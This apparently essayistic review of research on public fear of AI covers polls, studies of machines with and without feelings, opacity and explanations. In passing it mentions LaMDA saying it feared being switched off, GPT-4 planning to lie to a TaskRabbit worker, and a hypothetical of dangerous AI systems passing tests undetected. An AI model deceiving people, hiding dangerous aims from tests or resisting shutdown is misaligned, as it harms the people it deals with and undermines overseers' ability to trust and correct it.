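Polling suggests that fear of advanced AI is widespread in the United States. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% are very concerned. The poll came out on 30 September, after public warnings about rogue AI agents that may have raised the figures.

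### What pollsters ask

Someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI can give the same answer to a question about human survival as someone who expects a superintelligence to take over. Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers worried people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. In a survey of 2,051 adults two weeks earlier, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac's 33% is lower partly because people had to choose one danger, so it leaves out anyone who fears rogue agents but fears human misuse more.

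Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years and 5% expected it to add jobs. The 71% isn't directly comparable to Quinnipiac's 73%, because Pew asked what people expected and Quinnipiac asked whether they were concerned. A person close to retirement might expect heavy job losses without worrying about them.

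In an earlier Pew survey, from August 2024, about seven in ten adults were extremely or very concerned about AI misusing people's personal information, about two thirds about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and a little over half about job losses. The closest figure in the Quinnipiac poll is the 38% who are very concerned about human survival. The comparison is rough because the polls are two years apart and used different scales, but it suggests that fear for human survival is widespread, though usually milder than worries about privacy, false information and work.

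Politics may also affect how much people fear AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats consider the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Democrats and Republicans presumably have similar ideas about whether machines can feel, so the gap probably comes from something else, such as how much they trust companies or want the government to regulate them. But CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow party, so the split may depend on the question asked.

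None of these questions was about whether AI seems alien, unfeeling or impossible to understand. Uğur and Dursun (2025) came somewhat closer in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, which divides anxiety about AI into parts. They gave 1,151 adults 63 statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the answers fell into nine groups. Two of the groups, confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI, are not fears, and willingness to learn had the highest average, at 4.03.

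General unease about AI averaged 3.70, and suspicion of surveillance and misuse averaged 3.39. Fear of a machine revolt, which includes the statement that AI may one day act against human control, averaged 3.03, close to the middle of the scale. Fear of job replacement averaged 2.88, and discomfort at dealing with AI directly was lowest, at 2.79. Participants were more troubled by what AI might do to society than by having to talk to it. Answers about revolt varied the most, so some participants probably held strong opinions on each side. Uğur and Dursun recruited participants in 2024 through mailing lists, social media and printed forms, so the averages do not represent any country's population.

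### Why surveys disagree

Surveys can also seem to contradict each other. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The Quinnipiac poll came more than three years later, so Americans may have changed their minds in between.

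Some people have probably become more afraid of AI, but survey answers seem to depend a lot on the wording of the question. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which covers a series of national surveys, reports that Americans saw more threat from AI in 2023 than in 2021. In the 2023 survey, 48% of adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*). Yet most people in another sample that year did not worry about an AI takeover. The same person could give both answers, just as many smokers accept that smoking kills people but do not worry about it from day to day.

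The samples also differed. Guingrich and Graziano recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants more familiar with technology had more favourable views of AI, while lonelier and more anxious participants had less favourable ones. In Uğur and Dursun's survey, however, people who used AI were slightly more anxious about it than people who didn't.

Since 2021, Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, and the share who say it does has risen from 37% to 52%. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years, before or around the time of Guingrich and Graziano's survey. Among adults under 30, the share has kept rising and is now 55%.

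People were uneasy about AI before they had chatbots to talk to. For "Scary Robots" (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal showed about a thousand people in Britain eight short accounts of a future with AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, about an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than concerned. The other two hopeful accounts made people more concerned than excited. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots, so many of them may have been picturing a metal body, whereas today's worry is about a mind without a body.

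### Distrust of a cold decision-maker

The evidence that missing emotion puts people off AI comes mainly from research on whether they will use it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard University and his colleagues reviewed this research in *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools* (2023) and sorted the reasons for people's resistance into five categories. People may dislike an AI tool because they cannot see how it works (opacity), it does not feel (emotionlessness), it seems unable to adapt to them (rigidity), it acts independently (autonomy) or it is not human (group membership).

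In *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI* (2023), Haslam, one of De Freitas's co-authors, explains that people expect an unfeeling tool to do badly at jobs that seem to need emotion, such as writing music or giving dating advice. One remedy is to describe the job more objectively, for instance by saying that the dating advice is based on a personality test. This could reassure people who doubt the tool's ability, but it would do little to reassure those who think an unfeeling machine might kill them.

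People sometimes prefer a machine because it seems to have no feelings about them. Haslam cites research finding that people who need medication for a sexually transmitted disease would rather deal with an AI tool than a person, because they expect it to judge them less. He discusses the fear of evil machines taking over the world, as in the film *I, Robot*, under autonomy rather than emotionlessness.

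In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about their fear of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how far a good member of each profession should be warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how far AI, at its full potential, could have each trait. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

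For each person and job, Dong and colleagues counted the traits on which AI's potential matched or exceeded what the job required. If someone thinks a doctor's intelligence should be 85 and that AI could reach 95, intelligence counts as a match. If the same person thinks a doctor's warmth should be 90 and that AI could reach only 40, warmth does not count. The total runs from 0 to 8, and the researchers predicted that people with higher totals would be less afraid.

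Each additional match went with only about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, and the count explained 0.4% of the variation in individual answers about fear. When the researchers compared the average for each job in each country, the count explained about 40%. Averaging over 500 people cancels out many individual quirks and leaves the patterns that people in a country share. The count is therefore quite useful for predicting whether Indians on average fear AI doctors more than AI journalists, but it barely helps predict how afraid a particular Indian will be.

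The study is often relevant to claims about cold machines, but warmth was only one of its eight traits, and a lack of warmth counted the same as a lack of intelligence. Other results suggest that coldness was not the main problem. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and people feared them more than the count of matching traits predicted. If coldness were the main problem, AI care workers should have stood out instead, because participants generally wanted care workers to be warm and judges to be fair.

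As a check on their model, Dong and colleagues looked separately at two factors that might explain the variation in average fear. People's views in each country of how warm, fair or imaginative AI could be explained less than 0.1% of it. Their expectations of whoever did the job explained about 28%, and fear was higher where people expected more.

Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. In the last three countries, jobs with more matching traits did not arouse less fear. Dong and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this, because a few exceptions among 20 countries could easily arise by chance.

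### Unease at a machine that feels

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. He had published a conversation in which it said that it was very afraid of being turned off and that this would be like dying. People reacted with fascination and deep unease, according to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026). If they were unsettled mainly by unfeeling machines, a chatbot that said it was afraid should have reassured them.

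In 2012, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, psychologists who had helped map minds by agency and experience, tried to explain the uncanny valley, the proposed drop from liking to unease when something looks almost human. The roboticist Masahiro Mori, who suggested the idea in 1970, attributed it to appearance. Gray and Wegner suspected that a human-like face disturbs people because it makes them think the machine can feel.

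In their first experiment, about 120 people watched a short video of a robot. Some saw its human-like face, and the others saw it from behind, with its wiring and mechanical parts exposed. Those who saw the face found the robot more unnerving and were more inclined to think it could feel. Statistically, the difference in perceived feeling accounted for the difference in unease, while how far people thought the robot could plan and act did not.

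Because a face changes many things at once, the second experiment didn't use one. Participants instead read about a powerful computer. In one version it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, in another it could plan and act independently but not feel, and in a third it was an ordinary computer with more power. Participants were most unnerved by the computer that could feel, although its appearance was no different.

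In the third experiment, participants read about a man who was normal, a man who could not plan, or a man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. They found the man without feelings the most unnerving. Gray and Wegner concluded that people consider feeling essential to humans and foreign to machines, and so are disturbed by a machine that feels or a person who doesn't. If that is right, an unfeeling machine should not be especially unnerving, because people expect machines not to feel.

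The second and third experiments each had fewer than 50 participants, which is very few for comparing three groups. But the idea has held up fairly well in later work. Jang and colleagues cite studies in which people found robots with feelings the eeriest, followed by robots that could only plan and act, and then robots described as mere tools. In 2017 Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler showed people the same conversation between two virtual characters who expressed empathy. Viewers found it eerier if they believed the characters were autonomous AIs than if they believed people were controlling them.

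Karl MacDorman challenged the theory in 2024 with a meta-regression, which pools many experiments and tests which of their features go with larger effects. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, a machine's appearance often affected eeriness more than a description of its feelings did, and the description's effect became negligible when people could also see the machine. But MacDorman added that perceived feeling remains important for AI without a body and will probably become more important as AI improves. Chatbot users see only text, so Gray and Wegner's faceless computer may be a better guide to chatbots than their robot.

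*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024), which Kurt Gray co-wrote, complicates his earlier theory. Oudah and colleagues point out that Gray and Wegner had compared only two appearances, one uncanny and one mechanical. They instead used a series of pictures that changed gradually from a machine into a human. People thought the most human-like robots had the most feeling but also found them the most pleasant, whereas a simple version of the theory predicts that they would be the most disturbing. The uncanny picture in the middle was unusual because people thought it had more feeling than the picture before it but slightly less agency. Oudah and colleagues chose this series from the five they had made because it had a deep dip in pleasantness, so the pattern needs testing on other pictures.

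### A counsellor that talks about being hurt

In most of these experiments, people read that a machine could feel, but Jang and colleagues had the machine bring up its own feelings. They recruited 193 Korean university students, with an average age of 23, for a counselling session with a chatbot called Cure. The session covered stress over studies, relationships and managing time. The researchers presented Cure as an AI, but they had written all its lines in advance, and the students chose from prepared replies.

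Half the students saw a picture of a faceless robotic device beside Cure's messages, and half saw a photograph of a woman. Cure also disclosed different amounts about itself. In one version it presented information about the students' problems as plain fact. In another it described a painful experience that someone else had told it about in counselling. In the last version it described the painful experience as its own and talked about how it had felt. Afterwards, students rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how close they felt to Cure. The averages, adjusted for what the students already thought about the minds of AI counsellors, were:

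| Cure's picture | Plain facts | Someone else's pain | Its own pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

With the picture of a device, students felt closest to Cure when it talked about another person's pain, and the benefit disappeared when it claimed to have been hurt itself. With the photograph of a woman, they felt closest when it claimed to have been hurt. Jang and colleagues also measured trust, meaning confidence in Cure's skill as a counsellor, and found a similar but weaker pattern. With the photograph, trust rose from 3.19 for plain facts to 4.26 when Cure described its own pain. With the device, trust fell to 3.60 when Cure did the same, though the differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance.

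Students did not rate these statements as more inappropriate than the others, whichever picture they saw. This is evidence against one explanation Jang and colleagues considered, that students thought it improper for a counsellor to confide so much at a first meeting. The researchers prefer an explanation like Gray and Wegner's, in which a strong claim to feelings conflicts with what people think a machine is. Alternatively, students may have thought the device was lying, since it is hard to believe that a robotic device has had a painful time at university. The researchers did not ask about deception.

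Jang and colleagues did not ask about fear or eeriness either, and a student who felt less close to Cure was not necessarily disturbed by it. The most striking score in the table, the peak of 4.21, depends on the 31 people left in that group after they removed 21 of the original 52. They did so, perhaps rightly, because many responses had arrived within a short time and looked unlike the rest. The experiment is better evidence that people's reactions to a machine's feelings depend on how it looks than that machines with feelings frighten them.

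### Autonomy against sentience

In stories about AI, machines usually become independent and conscious at the same moment, so it is hard to tell which change alarms people. Pauketat and colleagues separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does sums, solves problems and summarises information. The researchers varied Corion's autonomy (its ability to govern itself) and its sentience (its ability to sense and feel).

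The stories about Corion mostly involve a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion turns itself on when the breeze cools the room, then decides to stop doing sums and read about wind and heat, while the version without autonomy stays off until somebody needs a calculation. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and remains content for a long time, while the version without sentience feels nothing. Participants then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements about AI in general, such as that robots and AIs may be harmful to future generations.

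The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only autonomy. Those who read about an autonomous Corion rated AI about half a point more harmful. The second, with 256 people, varied only sentience, and reading about a sentient Corion raised the harm ratings by about the same amount. But people in the second experiment may have been reacting to autonomy they had assumed rather than to sentience itself. Reading that Corion could feel made them rate it about 37 points more autonomous on a 100-point scale, although the description of its feelings did not mention autonomy.

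The other two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, tested this by stating in every version whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. In both, autonomy again raised perceived harm, while sentience had no detectable effect. Autonomy therefore made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, and sentience did so in one of the three. The effect of autonomy was always small, explaining only 0.3% of the variation in people's answers in the largest experiment. Autonomy never increased support for banning advanced AI.

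One of the four versions of Corion acts for itself and feels nothing, so these experiments come close to testing the popular picture of an alien mind. People did not find this version more threatening than the autonomous Corion that enjoyed the breeze, so the results don't support the idea that missing emotion makes an independent machine more frightening. Feeling affected perceived harm in only one experiment, and there the unfeeling Corion seemed safer.

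The result is limited because the most Corion does independently is read about the weather, and any feelings it has are mostly pleasant. People might care much more about a machine's lack of pity if it controlled a hospital or an army. Participants also judged AI in general after reading about a single assistant, which probably weakened every effect. Still, the claim that emotionlessness causes the fear of AI needs experimental evidence that removing a machine's feelings makes it more frightening, and Pauketat and colleagues found no such effect in three tests.

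### How people can distrust coldness and dislike feeling

The same people can be uneasy about AI that lacks feelings and about AI that has them, so the research on coldness and the research on feeling machines need not contradict each other. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience (the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view) to perform as well as a human therapist or judge. Yet 59% of the public also agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and only 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

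Someone can think, without contradiction, that only a being able to feel is fit to judge and that building a machine able to feel would be dangerous. That person can simply want human judges.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to decide who gets a liver transplant. A patient may distrust it because it cannot know what a refusal means to him. He is unlikely to feel better if it tells him that its decisions distress it. Companies that respond to complaints about cold software by having it talk about its emotions may fail to reduce this distrust and also leave people dealing with a machine that claims to suffer.

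Whether people distrust an unfeeling machine also depends on what they want from it. Oudah and colleagues had 150 people play two games with a robot for money. In one, people could give the robot part of a sum, expecting nothing back, and they gave more if they had read that it could feel pain. In the other, the experimenters tripled whatever people sent and the robot decided how much to return, so sending money required trust. Reading that the robot could feel made no difference there, but people sent more if they had read that it could plan and control itself. Self-control, which is closely related to autonomy, made the robot seem more dependable rather than more threatening.

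However, people seem to welcome some sign of a mind in a companion. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) had passers-by talk for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jackie. Some had read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotion, and others that Jackie had neither. The first group doubted somewhat less that they could feel in sync with Jackie, but they were no more convinced that it could inspire or fulfil them. Both groups were fairly sceptical overall, and the study did not measure fear.

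In Gray and Wegner's study, people were disturbed by a man who lacked feelings and by a computer that had them. Jang's students reacted in a broadly similar way, warming to a claim of pain when it appeared beside a woman's photograph but not when it appeared beside a picture of a device. People who regard AI as a tool may therefore be untroubled by its lack of emotion, while people who have come to treat a chatbot as a person may be shocked to find that it feels nothing. If so, coldness could cause more fear as more people have long personal conversations with AI. None of these studies followed people for long enough to test this.

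Hinton suggests that people stay calm about AI partly because they believe it cannot feel. The 59% in Dreksler's survey fit this suggestion, as does the one experiment in which a sentient Corion made AI seem more harmful, but the two larger Corion experiments do not. The public is also less calm than he supposes, since 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival. People seem to distrust unfeeling machines in jobs where they want sympathy or fairness, but so far there is little sign that AI's lack of feeling is why they fear it turning against them. An AI that acts for itself worries them a little more, whether or not it can feel.

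## Whether not knowing how a machine decides causes the fear

Opacity might explain why people fear that AI will turn against them, if missing emotion does not. Jacob Coxon found superintelligence terrifying because nobody fully understands it, and De Freitas and his colleagues listed opacity as one of five reasons people resist AI tools. But few people can explain how a refrigerator works and hardly anyone fears one, so not knowing how a machine works must frighten people only under some conditions.

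### When the unknown is frightening

H. P. Lovecraft, who invented the shoggoth, wrote in 1927 that the oldest and strongest kind of fear is fear of the unknown. In *Into the unknown*, the psychologist Nicholas Carleton (2016) quotes him and defines this fear more exactly as a tendency to feel fear because information seems to be missing. Missing information makes it harder to predict what will happen and to do anything about it. A skydiver who knows nothing about the quality of a parachute might take a second one, look up how often parachutes fail, or refuse to jump.

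People who feel safe enough are often curious about the unknown rather than afraid of it. Carleton compares a charging Rottweiler with one asleep in a cage. The caged dog is much less frightening if the observer is sure that it is asleep and that the cage will hold. By the same reasoning, an AI that nobody understands should frighten people less if they are confident they can contain it.

In a second review, *Fear of the unknown* (2016), Carleton proposed that this fear may be the fundamental one beneath all anxiety. He meant the proposal to be provocative. According to *A preliminary comparison of fundamental fears related to anxiety*, he had narrowed the candidates to fear of death, fear of pain and fear of the unknown. Fear of superintelligence could draw on all three. The Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival were worried about death, whether or not AI's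 unreadable reasoning also worried them.

Research on creepiness describes a milder reaction that may fit chatbots better. McAndrew and Koehnke point out in *On the nature of creepiness* (2016) that a mugger with a gun is terrifying but not creepy, because the victim knows what the threat is. A creepy person leaves others unsure whether there is any threat, so they can neither relax nor justify running away. McAndrew and Koehnke think people evolved to stay alert in such cases because overreacting to a stray cat in a dark alley does much less harm than ignoring an attacker could.

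McAndrew and Koehnke surveyed 1,341 people about what makes a person creepy. Respondents agreed strongly with the statement "I am uncomfortable because I cannot predict how he or she will behave", giving it an average of 4.33 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the statement supplies a reason along with the feeling, and people may have accepted the reason because it sounded plausible. Respondents were neutral, at 2.96, about whether they usually understand a creepy person's intentions. McAndrew and Koehnke count this neutral result as support for their theory, although the theory seems to predict that people would disagree that they understand those intentions.

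The survey also suggests a link between seeming cold and being hard to read. Respondents thought a creepy person more likely to show little emotion (3.62) than a lot of it (3.15). People judge each other's intentions partly from faces and voices, so someone who shows no feeling is harder to predict. Some of the unease that people attribute to a machine's coldness could come from the lack of cues to its intentions.

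Langer and König (2018) studied creepy technology directly in *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)*. They showed 153 people in Germany, most of them students, a video filmed from the point of view of someone whose computer freezes and will not restart. The person starts typing a message to a friend, but before they send it, a stranger from "Computer Solutions" phones, describes the fault and offers to fix it. Participants then rated how unpleasant the situation felt and how unsure they were about what to think or do.

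People who found the situation less transparent were more unsure what to do (a correlation of −0.34), but the link between transparency and unpleasant feelings was weak enough to be chance (−0.14). People who felt less able to control the situation reported both more uncertainty (−0.34) and more unpleasant feelings (−0.35). These are correlations from a single video, so they can't show what caused the feelings. They suggest that failing to understand a technology confuses people, but that being unable to control it upsets them more than not understanding it does.

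### Unknown risks and dreaded risks

The psychologist Paul Slovic found a similar difference in how people judge hazards. His article Perception of Risk, published in Science in 1987, maps 81 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear war, using people's ratings of qualities such as newness and controllability. The ratings fell largely along two dimensions, how unknown a risk is and how much it is dreaded. Unknown risks are new, hard to observe and poorly understood by scientists, and may have delayed effects. Dreaded risks are uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and often fatal, and people do not choose to run them.

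In Slovic's work on risk perception, dread predicted how risky non-experts thought a hazard was, and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, much better than unfamiliarity did. Microwave ovens, then fairly new, scored high on unfamiliarity and low on dread, while nuclear war was dreaded but familiar.

Superintelligence would probably score high on both dimensions, so people's fear of it does not show which one is responsible. People can also fear things that are well understood. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years ahead with physics taught in schools. If they announced that a large one was going to hit the earth and that nobody could deflect it, people would be terrified, and understanding orbits better would not calm them.

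### The judge and the algorithm

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a car without its owner's consent. He got six years, partly because a computer program had rated him as likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed, arguing that the program's workings were a trade secret, so nobody could tell how it had reached its rating. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) use his case to ask why people seem less worried about the decisions of judges, recruiters and doctors, which nobody can inspect either.

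People want somewhat fuller explanations from machines than from humans. In three experiments described in *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, about 200 people each rated how far a decision-maker should have to explain itself, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.79 for a sentencing algorithm and 5.17 for a judge, 5.66 and 4.73 in hiring, and 5.77 and 5.43 in medical imaging. People wanted explanations from humans too, since all the human averages were above the midpoint of 4.

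Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. They tested this with a method that psychologists had used on everyday devices. People are usually confident that they know how a zip works, but their confidence falls when someone asks them to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

In the first experiment, 400 people read about a parole decision in which either a judge or an algorithm estimated the risk that a prisoner would reoffend. Half of them immediately rated how well they understood the way this was done, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The other half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they got stuck, and then gave their rating. Two more experiments did the same for hiring and for medical scans. The average ratings were:

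| Who decides | Rated at once | Rated after explaining | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Parole algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Hiring algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Scan-reading algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

Each drop is a difference between two separate groups, so it doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. But the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the drop is a fair estimate of how having to explain affects confidence. It was more than twice as large for the judge as for the parole algorithm, which reduced the judge's lead from 1.39 points to 0.19.

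People overrated their understanding of both, but overrated their understanding of the judge much more. Someone who calls the algorithm a black box is therefore more accurate about the algorithm than about the judge. After people had tried to explain the decisions, their rated understanding was still 0.80 higher for the recruiter than for the algorithm, perhaps because many had been through job interviews and did know something about recruiters. Bonezzi and colleagues inferred the illusion of understanding from the fall in confidence and did not check the explanations for accuracy. Some of the fall may reflect a stricter standard for what counts as understanding.

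### Why other people seem easier to understand

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to projection. When people are asked how a judge assesses a prisoner, they imagine how they would do it themselves and assume the judge does much the same. They do this less with an algorithm because it seems less like them.

To test this, the researchers changed what people believed about their own abilities. They told half of another 400 participants that predicting reoffending is fairly easy and that ordinary people are good at it, and told the rest that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. Those told it was easy had a large illusion of understanding the judge. Their rated understanding fell by 1.38 points after they tried to explain, compared with 0.48 for those told it was difficult. For the algorithm, the drops were 0.72 and 0.91, a difference that could be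 due to chance. People applied beliefs about their own abilities to the judge, but the researchers did not detect them doing the same with the algorithm.

People's ratings of how well they understood their own way of judging the risk also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with their ratings for the algorithm (0.48). The correlation for the algorithm is still well above zero. People may project onto algorithms too, as Bostrom complained, or some participants may just have given high ratings to everything.

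In Experiment 3, people read about either a radiologist or an AI that examined scans for osteoarthritis, a disease of the joints. Some first wrote about how they fundamentally differed from the radiologist or the AI. Without this exercise, people's confidence that they understood the radiologist fell by 1.06 points when they tried to explain her work. With it, their confidence fell by only 0.36 points, mainly because it started lower (3.25 instead of 4.17). The exercise made the radiologist seem about as hard to understand as the AI, but it had no reliable effect on how well people thought they understood the AI.

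Calling AI an alien mind prompts people to do much the same exercise. The label probably adds little for a program that reads scans, which people already consider unlike themselves. It could have more effect for a chatbot that jokes and sympathises like a friend, because people project more of themselves onto it to begin with, but these experiments did not include one.

Bonezzi and colleagues also ran a hiring experiment in which the illusion of understanding recruiters led people to trust recruiters more than algorithms. They warn that projecting one's own thinking onto recruiters can also reduce trust in them. A man who knows he would be inclined to hire other men, for example, may expect a recruiter to do the same and so prefer an algorithm.

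### Explanations that reassure

If opacity makes people avoid machines, explanations should help. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, tested this in five experiments with 2,699 people, recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions. They therefore thought they understood these decisions better than an algorithm's, which made them less willing to use the algorithm. A brief explanation of how the algorithm worked increased their willingness.

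The explanation nearly closed the gap between the doctor and the algorithm in one experiment and roughly halved it in another. The researchers also placed Google advertisements for an app that checks moles for skin cancer. The advertisements appeared 14,013 times, and people clicked about twice as often on the version that mentioned comparing the shape, size and colour of moles. The experiments are better evidence than the clicks, because a more specific advertisement might attract more clicks even if nobody minds not knowing how the app decides.

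The explanations in these studies were very simple. Participants learned, for example, that the algorithm compares a photograph with a library of harmless and cancerous moles. This is accurate, but it would not help anyone predict which moles the algorithm will get wrong. People seem to want to feel that they understand the system, and a single diagram can give them that feeling even though the system remains nearly as opaque as before.

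Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who merely believed they could get an explanation of an algorithm felt they understood it better, although they had not read the explanation. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment, and warn that it can lead people to rely on an algorithm without good reason. A company could therefore reassure its customers by publishing a long technical report that few of them will read.

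However, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* and call the evidence that explanations build trust mixed. One likely reason is that people want to know whether a system is morally good as well as whether it works. Many people object to autonomous weapons mainly because they consider them less moral than human soldiers, even if the weapons would be more efficient. Explaining better how such a weapon selects its targets would not resolve that objection.

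### The double-standard argument

It may be unfair to fear machines for being opaque if human minds are opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, a 2019 article by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human ones are. Human decision-makers usually justify themselves by giving reasons, such as a borrower's missed payments, and nobody asks them to explain what their neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues think that machines should give the same sort of explanation and that regulators should not demand more.

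People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable. In a 2005 Swedish experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

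Some philosophers reply that giving a reason also commits a person to it. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will face complaints if she hires an equally inexperienced candidate the next day, so she has an incentive to follow that reason from then on. Some evidence for this comes from later versions of the Swedish experiment, in which people tended to stick with the choice they had been tricked into defending. A separate program that produces explanations for a black box does not affect what the black box does next.

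Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but still thinks they need closer inspection. He worries about the kind of process that the opacity hides. Human thinking evolved slowly, varies little from person to person, and has been open to observation for a very long time. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data towards very different goals. Hill argues that however obscure a human decision-maker's mind may be, nothing in it will lead to a decision to turn the universe into paperclips, whereas something in an AI's might if Bostrom is right.

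Hill is too generous to people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to bring on an apocalyptic war. But Hill's argument needs only a difference of degree between people and machines, and it gives two good reasons to fear human opacity less. The first is that projection works fairly well between similar minds, even if people overestimate how well. A driver cannot explain how an oncoming driver's brain works, but she can expect him to stay on his side of the road because he does not want to die either. The second is that people have long experience of one another.

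Experience alone can teach people much about how an unfamiliar kind of mind will behave, as it has with dogs. A dog's mind differs from ours in many ways, and owners often misread it, but people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know fairly well which situations make them bite. A new AI model has no comparable record, and companies may replace it within months with another that behaves differently. People may also misjudge it by assuming it thinks as they do, however human it sounds. Hill accepts that his argument would apply equally to new kinds of human. He would not entrust decisions to people who changed as fast as AI and might be just as indifferent to everyone else.

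In Hill's argument, opacity is a problem only when there is already some reason to expect danger, because it prevents people from finding out whether the danger is real. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems have dangerous aims, but all 1,000 behave perfectly in tests. The tests don't distinguish the dangerous systems from the safe ones, so a system picked at random still has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If inspectors could read the systems' reasoning well enough to catch 80 of the dangerous ones, without wrongly flagging any safe ones, 20 of the remaining 920 would be dangerous, and the chance would fall to about 2%. If none of the systems were dangerous to begin with, the chance would be zero, however opaque they were.

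### From decision tools to superintelligence

The experiments by Bonezzi and Cadario concern tools that do one job. A person who avoids a skin-cancer app because he doesn't understand it probably worries that it might miss a tumour, not that it might escape human control. He can also go to a doctor instead, whereas nobody could opt out of a superintelligence. The researchers measured how well people felt they understood a tool, how much they trusted it and how willing they were to use it, but not whether they feared it. If not understanding a decision-maker were frightening in itself, people who had just failed to explain how a radiologist works should have become afraid of radiologists, and it seems unlikely that many did.

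The more recent *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) deals with the broader fear of advanced AI, though it did not measure opacity. It reports on a talk and two-sided conversation held at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who had known least about the subject tended to raise their estimates the most.

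After learning more about AI risk, these people raised their estimates of it. They also became more confident, and those whose confidence grew more tended to raise their estimates more. If people feared AI simply because they lacked information, the estimates should have fallen. But the audience learned about the danger rather than how to read a model's reasoning, and an estimate of risk is not a feeling of fear. People who attend such an event are also unusual, and this audience's starting estimate of 50% was already far above Hinton's 10% to 20%.

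Understanding how a machine decides can frighten people if what they learn is bad. GPT-4 wrote out its plan to lie to a Taskrabbit worker in plain English, and the story still alarmed people. A superintelligence with readable plans to get rid of humanity would be scarier than an opaque one that might mean well.

Lack of control may explain more of the fear than opacity does. Langer and König linked unpleasant feelings more closely to a lack of control than to a lack of transparency. Slovic's dreaded hazards are ones people feel unable to control, and in the Corion experiments, an assistant that acted for itself made AI seem slightly more harmful. An experiment could separate the two causes by describing the same powerful AI to everyone, while varying whether scientists can follow its reasoning and whether people can switch it off. If control matters more, people should be less afraid of an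 opaque AI they can switch off than of a readable one they cannot.

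## How much of a machine's reasoning people can read

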